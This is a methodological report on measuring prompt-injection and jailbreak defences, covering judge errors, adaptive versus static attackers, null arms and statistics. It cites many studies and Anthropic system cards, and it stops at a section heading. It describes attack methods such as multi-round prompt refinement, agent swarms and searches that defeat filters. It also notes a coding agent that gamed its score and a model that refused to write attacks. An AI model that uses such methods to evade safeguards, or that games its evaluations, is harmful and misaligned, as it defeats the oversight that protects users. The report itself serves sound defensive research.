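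The correction is only as good as the estimates of Se and Sp, which come from a sample that humans have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

where r is the observed rate, n the number of attacks, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled failures and successes. With 10,000 attacks and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the corrected rate in the example is 1% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Almost all of that comes from the 100 labelled failures. Running more attacks would barely help.

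When successes are rare, checking by hand is more efficient. People could review all 268 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the 9,732 unflagged ones. They would confirm 70 successes in the first group and expect to find about three in the second. Applying the Wilson interval for three in 1,000 to all the unflagged runs, then adding the 70 confirmed successes, puts the true rate between 0.8% and 1.6% if the reviewers are right.

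A judge's error rates measured in one test may not hold in another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Error rates also vary between prompts. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all the jailbreaks that one judge reported on the 20 hardest prompts were false positives.

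If a judge reports no successes, the formula can't recover any that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that found no defects in a batch of an agent's conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The upper bound of 0.42% for zero successes in 720 runs against Claude Code assumes that the judge misses nothing. Dividing that bound by the judge's sensitivity corrects it to 0.6% if the judge catches 70% of successes, and to 2.1% if it catches 20%.

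### What happens when the judge is replaced

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). Each method used the same 50 harmful requests on each model, giving 150 cases per method. Three judges scored the results. The first, keyword matching, counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave each answer a risk score. The third, the model Qwen3-30B, used the StrongREJECT scoring guide to assess whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

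| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a model refines the prompt over several rounds) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception (a story within a story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on some attacks and more lenient on others, so the judges don't differ only in strictness.

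Part of the spread comes from how the researchers chose among several answers to one request. Keyword matching counted the attack as a success if any answer lacked a refusal. The classifier judged the answer that a separate scorer had picked, and for Qwen3-30B the researchers used the highest score it gave to any answer. But DeepInception produced only one answer per request, and its success rate still ranged from 0% to 66%.

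The researchers also sent Llama 2 the original requests, with no jailbreak, 100 times each. With one answer per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. An informal check by hand suggested about 42%. Repeating a request gives the model more chances to comply, but it also increases the chance that the judge will err at least once. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would, over 50 independent answers per request, report a success on 39.5% of requests even if no answer were harmful.

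The study shows how far judges can disagree but not which judge is right, because the researchers ran the full experiment once and didn't validate Qwen3-30B against human labels.

### When the judge also guides the attack or the defence

In the October study, Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the intermediate rounds of PAIR. An attack guided by the same model that scores it may earn high scores without producing anything harmful. Nguyen and colleagues disclosed the overlap but did not measure its effect. PAIR scored lower with Qwen3-30B than with the classifier, while persuasion scored much higher, so the direction of any effect is unclear.

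Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap more directly in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by repeating an attack that samples many answers and submits the most promising one. The success rate was only modestly higher when the final judge chose the answer than when a separate scorer did. However, the attack's designers had trained that scorer in the same way as the judge, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes.

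A defence can look stronger than it is if it uses the same judge that scores the attacks. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could use the judge as an output filter and block everything it classifies as unsafe. The measured attack success rate would then be zero by definition.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of something beyond the cases observed, like a survival rate in a drug trial. A comparison is sound if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure those quantities (measurement validity). Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails the first condition, however many patients take part. To check either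 condition, a reader needs to know the success criterion, the range of harmful goals, the attacker's resources and how the tester combined repeated attempts.

One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 chances to succeed on each request and the older one had only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, though a different judge scored the answers.

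A measured attack success rate can be wrong because of the requests or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They also give an example of two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

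Trajectory Labs gave Claude Code and Codex the same scenarios, number of runs and definition of success, which mostly meets the first condition. Whether the comparison meets the second depends on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged about 6% of Codex's runs as successful attacks, and none of Claude Code's, could produce the same chart even if the two products were equally secure. Such an error is unlikely if a program checked for stolen data, but harder to rule out if a model read the logs.

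The argument applies only to comparisons of attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable just for showing that an attack exists, as Rehberger's did. Their conditions are also stricter than some decisions require, since even a good deal of measurement error may not explain a very large gap between two products.

### What to disclose about scoring

A security claim should define a successful attack precisely enough for someone outside the study to score a transcript. The definition should cover whether partial steps count, whether an action the agent later reversed counts, and how to treat runs that crash or reach a limit.

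A paper should name the judge model and its version, and give its instructions and the score that counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues note that accuracy checks on the original StrongREJECT judge don't apply to another model using the same scoring guide. Readers also need to know whether the judge was used to build the attacks or is part of the defence.

Developers should report a judge's agreement with human labels as separate false-positive and false-negative rates, with the number of labelled examples behind each. A single accuracy figure can mislead because, if 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that marks every attack as a failure is 99% accurate. The labelled sample should include runs that the judge didn't flag. A comparison between products needs separate error rates for each product.

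Finally, sample transcripts let readers apply their own definition of a successful attack. A laboratory can usually publish the log of an agent handling a fake invoice, though it can't safely publish a working recipe for a weapon. The most useful transcripts come from borderline runs, which for the Trajectory Labs test would be any in which Claude Code began to follow an injected instruction and then stopped.

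## How hard the attacker tried

A low attack success rate may come from a strong defence or a weak attacker. To tell which, readers need to know what the attacker knew, whether the attacker could change tactics after failing, and the attack budget, meaning the attempts, computing power and human time available.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that nobody designed against the defence being tested. The attacks usually come from earlier papers or competitions, where they worked on other models. This makes a static test easy to run and repeat. But developers can read the same papers, and some train their defences on the same attacks or similar ones. A good score then shows that the defence stops known attacks, but not whether it would stop an attacker who tries something else after those fail.

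An adaptive attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes both adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. The non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and always uses the same pop-up and landing page. The adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, read its responses or the defence's explanations, and refine the attack for each defence separately. Some tests fall in between, such as the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, which used attacks tuned on an older model.

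Security specialists normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's writing on military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak because staff change jobs, vendors publish papers, and anyone can buy the product and experiment on it. A user can replace a stolen password in a minute, but a vendor whose defence depends on a secret design has to replace the whole defence for every customer at once if that design leaks.

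### Image classifiers, 2017–2020

Researchers had already encountered this problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier mislabels because of changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. Most attacks find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

Many defences against adversarial examples failed soon after publication. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods in 2017. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them disrupted the gradient that standard attacks follow. Those attacks failed, but images that could fool the models still existed, and adaptive attacks got past all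 seven defences.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned such lessons into a checklist. The list includes stating a precise threat model, assuming that the attacker knows the defence, attacking the whole system and describing every attack with all its settings. Some items are checks on the attack itself. Attacks that take many steps should do better than single-step attacks, and adaptive attacks should do better than any others. If they don't, the attack that underperformed is probably flawed, and its low success rate is poor evidence that the defence works.

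By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one, including those with adaptive tests. They reported on all thirteen, so the result doesn't depend on leaving out defences they couldn't break. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

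### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models mostly went back to static tests, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences in four groups:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers.
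- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that try to recognise attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For example, MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and treats any action that recurs as the work of an injection.

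The team used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks adapt a method for attacking image classifiers so that it works on text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for progress. In search attacks, a model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. For human attacks, the team ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team chose whichever methods seemed most likely to work on each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

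Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with the 2% originally reported. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Seven of the defences can be added to an existing agent, and the team tested these with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 selected cases from AgentDojo. The static attack in the table is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

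| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The static results were a poor guide to the adaptive ones. The static attack had a 0% success rate against both PIGuard and MELON, but the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. The 71% has a Wilson interval of about 61% to 80%, so PIGuard probably resisted this search better than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this advantage would last if PIGuard's developers tuned it to flag fewer harmless inputs. The search attack's success rate also depended on the base model. With GPT-5 Mini instead of Gemini, it ranged from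 47% to 81% across the defences. The team believes a larger budget would have raised those rates, but didn't test this.

Knowing the defence helped the attacker. On another base model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about it. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code.

People as a group did better than the search attack in the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. But of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored lower than the search attack. Most submissions in the competition failed. In one challenge, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

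Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original benchmark. The 98% for RPO is the rate of harmful answers, while the 96% for MetaSecAlign is the rate of hijacked agents. The results show that the original evaluations were misleading, which was the aim, but they don't rank the defences.

### Defences that restrict an agent's actions

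The study left out defences such as CaMeL, which have the agent plan its actions before it reads untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attacks were bound to fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader class of defences that includes CaMeL. These defences use fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions it may take, whatever it has been persuaded to attempt, so they don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. Most of the evidence for them comes from static benchmarks, which the paper argues could prove as misleading as they did for filters and training.

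In June 2026 they published a protocol for testing these defences. The attacker knows the rules and tries to get round them in four ways:

- optimising the wording of an injection against the deployed defence
- making untrusted data look as if it came from a trusted source
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- leaking information through side channels, such as error messages, that the rules don't cover

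Testers report how often attacks succeed, how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how much the defence slows it down.

The first run tested Progent, which checks each of the agent's actions against a list of what is allowed. A language model writes and updates that list, and the adaptive attack targeted this model by presenting the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step. The agent was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, working on banking, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent.

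This result is encouraging for Progent but weak evidence about adaptive attackers. Under the 2019 checklist, an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is a warning sign. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that theirs may have done worse because the wording that made the action look harmless to Progent also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They tried one hand-written template and no automated optimisation, so they covered only a small part of their own protocol. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all three averages. They repeated the study three times with similar results, but on the same cases. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools of this type, though they are open about these limits and call the result preliminary.

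*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a more persistent attacker. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from the model under nine defence configurations, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can check for a known secret much more easily than it can decide whether an email or a payment is what the user wanted.

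### Weak attackers can pass for strong ones

Progent's test was called adaptive, but that description is open to doubt, as it is for many other tests. An attacker with full knowledge of a defence and hundreds of attempts can still attack it badly. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how small the difference between a weak attack and a strong one may be. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack that Circuit Breakers' developers had used in their own evaluation, and it then succeeded every time on both released models.

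Automated attackers add another problem because they are language models with safety training. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used a method in which one model writes injections, another scores them, and the best are revised further. Against GPT-5, injections meant to work across many tasks succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini was the attacker and 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 was. Everything else in the test was the same, so a company that used the cheaper attacker could have reported a success rate almost twelve times lower.

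GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to attack, which was part of the trouble. In one set of results, 37% of its injections were empty and another 10% contained only a refusal. It also wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. After the researchers reworded its instructions, empty injections fell to 2%, but written refusals rose to 21%. A tester who never reads the failed attacks could easily count these refusals as successes for the defence.

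The clearest evidence on attacker strength comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026). By then, frontier models resisted nearly all the standard static attacks, and attacks that people had written for a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers tested whether this meant the problem was solved. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. They ran it in 100 scenarios, with different models as the attacker.

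In the main comparison, the three weaker Gemini models broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts each. By the rule of three, that result alone would support a claim that under 3% of such scenarios can be broken. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within the full 320.

The team switched off all protections outside the model, so the 34% isn't a success rate for Google's products. Its scenarios also used harmless goals, such as logging made-up health data in the middle of a tutoring task. A model might follow such an instruction but still refuse to steal a password. The researchers chose harmless goals to separate a model's resistance to injected instructions from its ability to spot harm, and they note that an attacker could chain harmless steps into a harmful result.

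Testers can check that their attacker isn't too weak by running it on a system known to be vulnerable. If it can't break that system, it shouldn't be used to certify another. Testers can also report results for several attackers of increasing strength, as Kurakin and colleagues did. If the success rate is still rising at the strongest attacker available, real attackers with better models will probably do better.

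### Results over all variants of an attack

Even a single attack method can be weak or strong, depending on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call each combination of settings a variant. They propose that papers publish the success rate of every variant tested, together with two summary measures:

variant sensitivity measure = (best success rate − mean success rate) ÷ best success rate

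union coverage = requests broken by at least one variant ÷ requests tested

Variant sensitivity is 0 if all variants do equally well, and close to 1 if one does far better than the rest. Union coverage measures how exposed a model is to an attacker who tries every variant.

They tested nine variants of PAIR, combining three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement, on 100 harmful requests. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded 69% of the time and the average was 39.7%, for a variant sensitivity of 0.425. Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded, was 88%. They also tested 36 variants of bijection learning, which teaches the model a letter-substitution code, then asks the harmful question in it. The best variant succeeded 81% of the time and the average was about 16%, for a variant sensitivity of 0.80. Union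 coverage was 100%.

Union coverage is the more useful of the two measures for judging a defence, because an attacker who fails with one variant can try another. But it doesn't separate the effect of using different variants from the effect of trying more times. Running the best variant 36 times might have broken as many requests as running 36 variants once each. More tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success.

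Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which variants the tester includes. In the bijection test, six of the 36 variants accounted for most of the successful attacks. Those six left all 26 letters unchanged, so they did not encode the text. Variant sensitivity would be 0.19 over those six alone, instead of 0.80 over all 36. A tester could raise the measure by adding variants that never work. The table of results for each variant is therefore more useful than either summary.

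Maple and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that only the best variant matters, since attackers will use it. They reply that the best variant still fails on some requests where other variants succeed. The second is that testing every variant costs too much. They reply that they only ask researchers to publish the variants they ran, and that many already run variants to choose their settings.

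### What to disclose about the attacker

A security claim should state:

- what the attacker knew: nothing, a published description of the defence, or its code and model weights
- what access the attacker had, and what came back after each attempt: a bare success or failure, the agent's reply, a filter's score or the model's reasoning
- whether the attacker could carry lessons from one scenario to the next
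- the budget: queries per scenario, computing time, the model that played the attacker, and the number, skill and hours of any human attackers
- whether the developer froze the defence before the attacks began
- the stopping rule
- the best attack found, with its own success rate, and the results for the other attacks and variants tried

*AttriGuard* (2026) reports much of this in a single paragraph. Its attacker has a description of the defence, can see which actions the defence blocked but not the model's internals, and gets 200 evaluations per test case.

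The feedback an attacker gets can change the result a great deal. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon when it could see the target's reasoning and none when it couldn't. Memory had a larger effect. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, it broke 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts without any stored strategies, and 95% when it could save strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios.

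Freezing matters because a developer can accidentally turn an adaptive test into a static one. Suppose testers find 50 working attacks, the developer trains the defence to stop them, and 49 then fail. The testers adapted those attacks to the old version, and the retest only repeats them. The 2% success rate is therefore weak evidence of the new version's security until the testers try to find new attacks against it.

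The stopping rule shows whether the attacker stopped because the attack was no longer improving or only because the budget ran out. In most cases, the search attack by Nasr and colleagues stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so more queries would have added little. By contrast, the success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% to 34% between 150 and 320 attempts, and might have kept rising. A graph of success rate against number of attempts lets readers see whether an attack had levelled off.

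*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) offers a sensible model for reporting the best attack. It runs six adaptive attacks on 40 cases and reports the highest success rate any of them achieved against each defence. An average over the six would make a defence look stronger for stopping the five weaker attacks, which a competent attacker would have dropped.

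### Can adaptive tests be standardised?

Adaptive tests make it difficult for buyers to compare products. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same tasks and attacks, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. As a result, it leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

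Testers can standardise the conditions of a test, but standardising the attacks would make them static. Each defence could face the same attacker model, with the same information and the same number of attempts. The attacks would still differ between defences, as they would in real life.

*Claudini* (2026) suggests that software can now do much of the tailoring too. Coding agents such as Claude Code were given more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed computing budget, and repeatedly rewrote the methods to improve them. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model for filtering unsafe messages, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 unfamiliar requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, new methods succeeded on all 50 test tasks, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The paper proposes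 that any new defence should at least survive such a search.

That is a reasonable minimum for defences whose developers can give testers the model's weights, which these methods need, but it doesn't replace human attackers. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and in one run the agent started gaming its score after it ran out of real improvements. The methods that broke MetaSecAlign had been developed on unrelated models, so that result demonstrates a strong general attack rather than a tailored one. Any fixed minimum will also become less informative as developers learn to pass it, which is why Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target.

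### Realistic attackers and published attacks

A full-strength attacker is unrealistic for some products. An assistant that reads only documents written by a company's own staff may never face an attacker with 800 attempts and a copy of the defence. Hosted services can also limit attempts and ban accounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* accepts that a developer may keep some things secret, but says a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it. It also says that increasing the time needed to break a defence from one second to ten does not make the defence more robust.

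That standard suits a claim about the defence itself. But a company deciding whether to deploy an assistant may care a lot about delay if it gives the company time to notice the attack. In that case, the claim should be narrower, such as "resisted ten attempts by an outsider who had never used the product", rather than that the product is secure. Some evidence suggests that outsiders are weaker. Hofer and colleagues found that one type of attack, when tuned on small open models, worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. But that doesn't protect a product that attackers can buy and practise on.

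The remaining objection is that publishing attack details helps criminals. Kurakin and colleagues report that most developers of adaptive attacks withhold their code or attacker models because they worry about misuse. As a result, other researchers can't rerun the attacks when a new model comes out. The one reproducible open-source attacker that Kurakin's team found succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model, while the team's own version succeeded in 6.

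Nasr and colleagues reply that secrecy is more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. *Claudini* releases its attacks and argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them. That argument is more convincing for general methods than for a working attack on a product in use, whose vendor needs time to respond. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, then released their own code.

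A company can disclose how hard its attackers tried without publishing any attacks. The number of queries, the attacker's knowledge and the stopping rule are of little use to a criminal. If the best attack is too dangerous to publish, the company can report its success rate and show the attack to an outside tester in confidence.

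## Null arms and utility cost: what the defence changes

Even with a strong attacker and an accurate judge, a low attack success rate doesn't show what the defence contributed. Some attacks would have failed without the defence, which may also have blocked a lot of legitimate work. A tester can separate these effects by running the same system with the defence on and off, each with and without attacks.

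| | Attack present | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence off | How often attacks work on the unprotected system | How many legitimate tasks the system completes, and how often it does harm anyway |
| Defence on | The attack success rate that companies usually publish | How many legitimate tasks it still completes, how many harmless requests it blocks, and how much slower and more expensive it is |

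The attack column gives the benefit of the defence. The other column gives its utility cost, meaning what legitimate users lose:

benefit = attack success rate with the defence off − attack success rate with it on

utility cost = share of legitimate tasks completed with the defence off − share completed with it on

Reports should give separate figures for delay, in seconds, and expense, in money. Testers should also record whether the agent finished the user's own task when an attack was present. An agent that stops work whenever it reads a suspicious sentence won't leak anything, but anyone who can put such a sentence on a web page can stop the agent.

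### Forms of null arm

In a clinical trial, an arm is a group of participants who all get the same treatment. A null arm is a comparison group that shows what would have happened anyway. The term isn't established in AI security, where researchers usually write "baseline", "no defence" or "without safeguards".

The simplest null arm has no defence. The tester removes it, keeps everything else the same and repeats the attacks.

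A sham defence is equivalent to a placebo. Suppose a 200-word warning about hidden instructions lowers the attack success rate from 10% to 6%. Any extra text can change how a model behaves, so the tester replaces the warning with 200 words about date formats. If the rate is still 6%, the warning's content made no difference. Prompting defences need this check most, since adaptive attacks got past two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, at least 95% of the time. A sham filter would block the same share of inputs as the real one, but at random. If that share is 30%, the sham filter stops about 30% of attacks without detecting any of them.

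A null arm can also leave out the attack and give the system only legitimate work. It is most useful when some of the harmless material looks like an attack, such as a security newsletter that quotes a prompt injection.

Finally, a test needs a positive control, which is at least one attack that the tester already knows will work. If that attack fails with the defence off, something is wrong with the test. The hostile page may not have loaded, or the judge may have missed the damage. Without a positive control, a result of zero successes could mean either that the defence blocked every attack or that the test was broken.

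### When most attacks fail anyway

Suppose a vendor reports that its filter stopped 98% of attacks, because 10 of 500 succeeded. The vendor then switches the filter off and tries another 500 attacks of the same kind, of which 20 succeed. So 96% of attacks fail without the filter, and the filter reduces the success rate by 2 percentage points.

With p₀ and n₀ for the success rate and number of attacks without the defence, and p₁ and n₁ for the same figures with it, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is

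(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁)

Here the range is about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the filter may stop nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have worked, or it may do nothing. The vendor could also truthfully say that the filter halved the attack success rate in its test. That sounds better than a 2-point reduction, but it rests on the same 30 successful attacks.

Using the same 500 attacks in both arms can give a more precise answer. An attack that succeeds both times, or fails both times, provides no evidence of a difference. Let b be the number of attacks that succeed only without the filter, and c the number that succeed only with it. The interval is then

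(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

If the 10 attacks that got through the filter were all among the 20 that worked without it, b is 10 and c is 0. The interval is then 0.8 to 3.2 points, and the filter almost certainly had an effect. If no attack succeeded both times, b is 20 and c is 10, and the interval is −0.1 to 4.1 again. A vendor that ran the same attacks with and without the filter already has b and c, and could publish them in one line.

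### Safeguards on and off in browser tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a browser test in which 31.5% of injection attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The number of scenarios broken at least once fell from 81 of 129 to five. A program in each test environment checked whether the injection had worked, and Anthropic counted only injections that the model had viewed, so a model got no credit for failing to reach the hostile page. The 0.5% is much stronger evidence for the safeguards than it would be alone, because the attacks worked on the unprotected model.

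In July 2026, Anthropic published results for several models with and without auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. With extended thinking on, they were:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | With auto mode | Scenarios broken without safeguards (of 129) | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
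| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 | 0 |

The three zeros differ in how strongly they support auto mode. An attack that fails on the unprotected model can't show whether auto mode would have stopped it, so only scenarios where the attack succeeded without safeguards are useful. Mythos 5 had 71 of these and Sonnet 5 had only nine. If they are typical of attacks that work on each model, zero failures means that auto mode's failure rate is below about 4% for Mythos 5 and 28% for Sonnet 5, with 95% confidence in each bound.

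The table overstates what a user gains by switching auto mode on. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always uses the probes, whether or not auto mode is on, but Anthropic removed them to compare the bare model with its safest set-up. For a Cowork user, the relevant null arm is the product with probes alone. The earlier test of Opus 4.8 may give a rough idea of the difference, if its safeguards resembled that default. Those safeguards let five scenarios through, compared with one for auto mode, but those numbers are too small to tell the two apart.

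An older browser test had the third arm that this comparison lacks. Anthropic ran the same kind of attacker against each model without safeguards, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. Each rate came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the 0.4-point difference between the first two is well within sampling error, even if every attempt was independent. Someone who saw only "7.6% with safeguards" would have credited the old safeguards with resistance that came from the model. The old safeguards helped somewhat more with Sonnet 4.5, where the three rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

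The tests of Opus 4.8 also share a weakness. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against Opus 4.8 with safeguards off and on. Replaying the same attacks makes the two arms comparable, but if the red-teamers developed them on a model without safeguards, the attacks were not designed to evade the safeguards. A stricter comparison would give a fresh adaptive attacker the same budget in each arm.

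### Safeguards and persistent attackers

How effective safeguards look can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.8 with thinking on, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%, a fall of about 70%. But when the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, safeguards cut the number of scenarios broken from 23 to 15 out of 40, a fall of about a third.

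In the computer-use test, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.14% without safeguards to 5.11% with them, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14. Anthropic explains that in one scenario no attempts succeeded without safeguards and one in 200 succeeded with them, and reports no statistically significant change. That is fair for a single model. However, the table compares results for four models, each with thinking on and off, and the number of broken scenarios rose in five of the eight comparisons and stayed the same in three. For Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on, it rose from six to nine even though the success rate per attempt nearly halved.

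Because these eight comparisons use the same 14 scenarios, they don't prove that the safeguards make anything worse. But they give no sign that the safeguards protect a computer-use agent against someone with 200 attempts. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 do show a fall within 200 attempts, and in July the number of broken scenarios for Mythos 5 fell from four to three.

A fair comparison changes only the defence. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applies this principle in an isolated-variable method drawn from a study of 14 models. The thinking setting, for example, can distort a comparison. Without safeguards, switching thinking off lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser test, but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in the coding test. A vendor that added a filter and changed the thinking setting in the same update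 could easily misjudge the filter's effect.

### How much harm the attack adds

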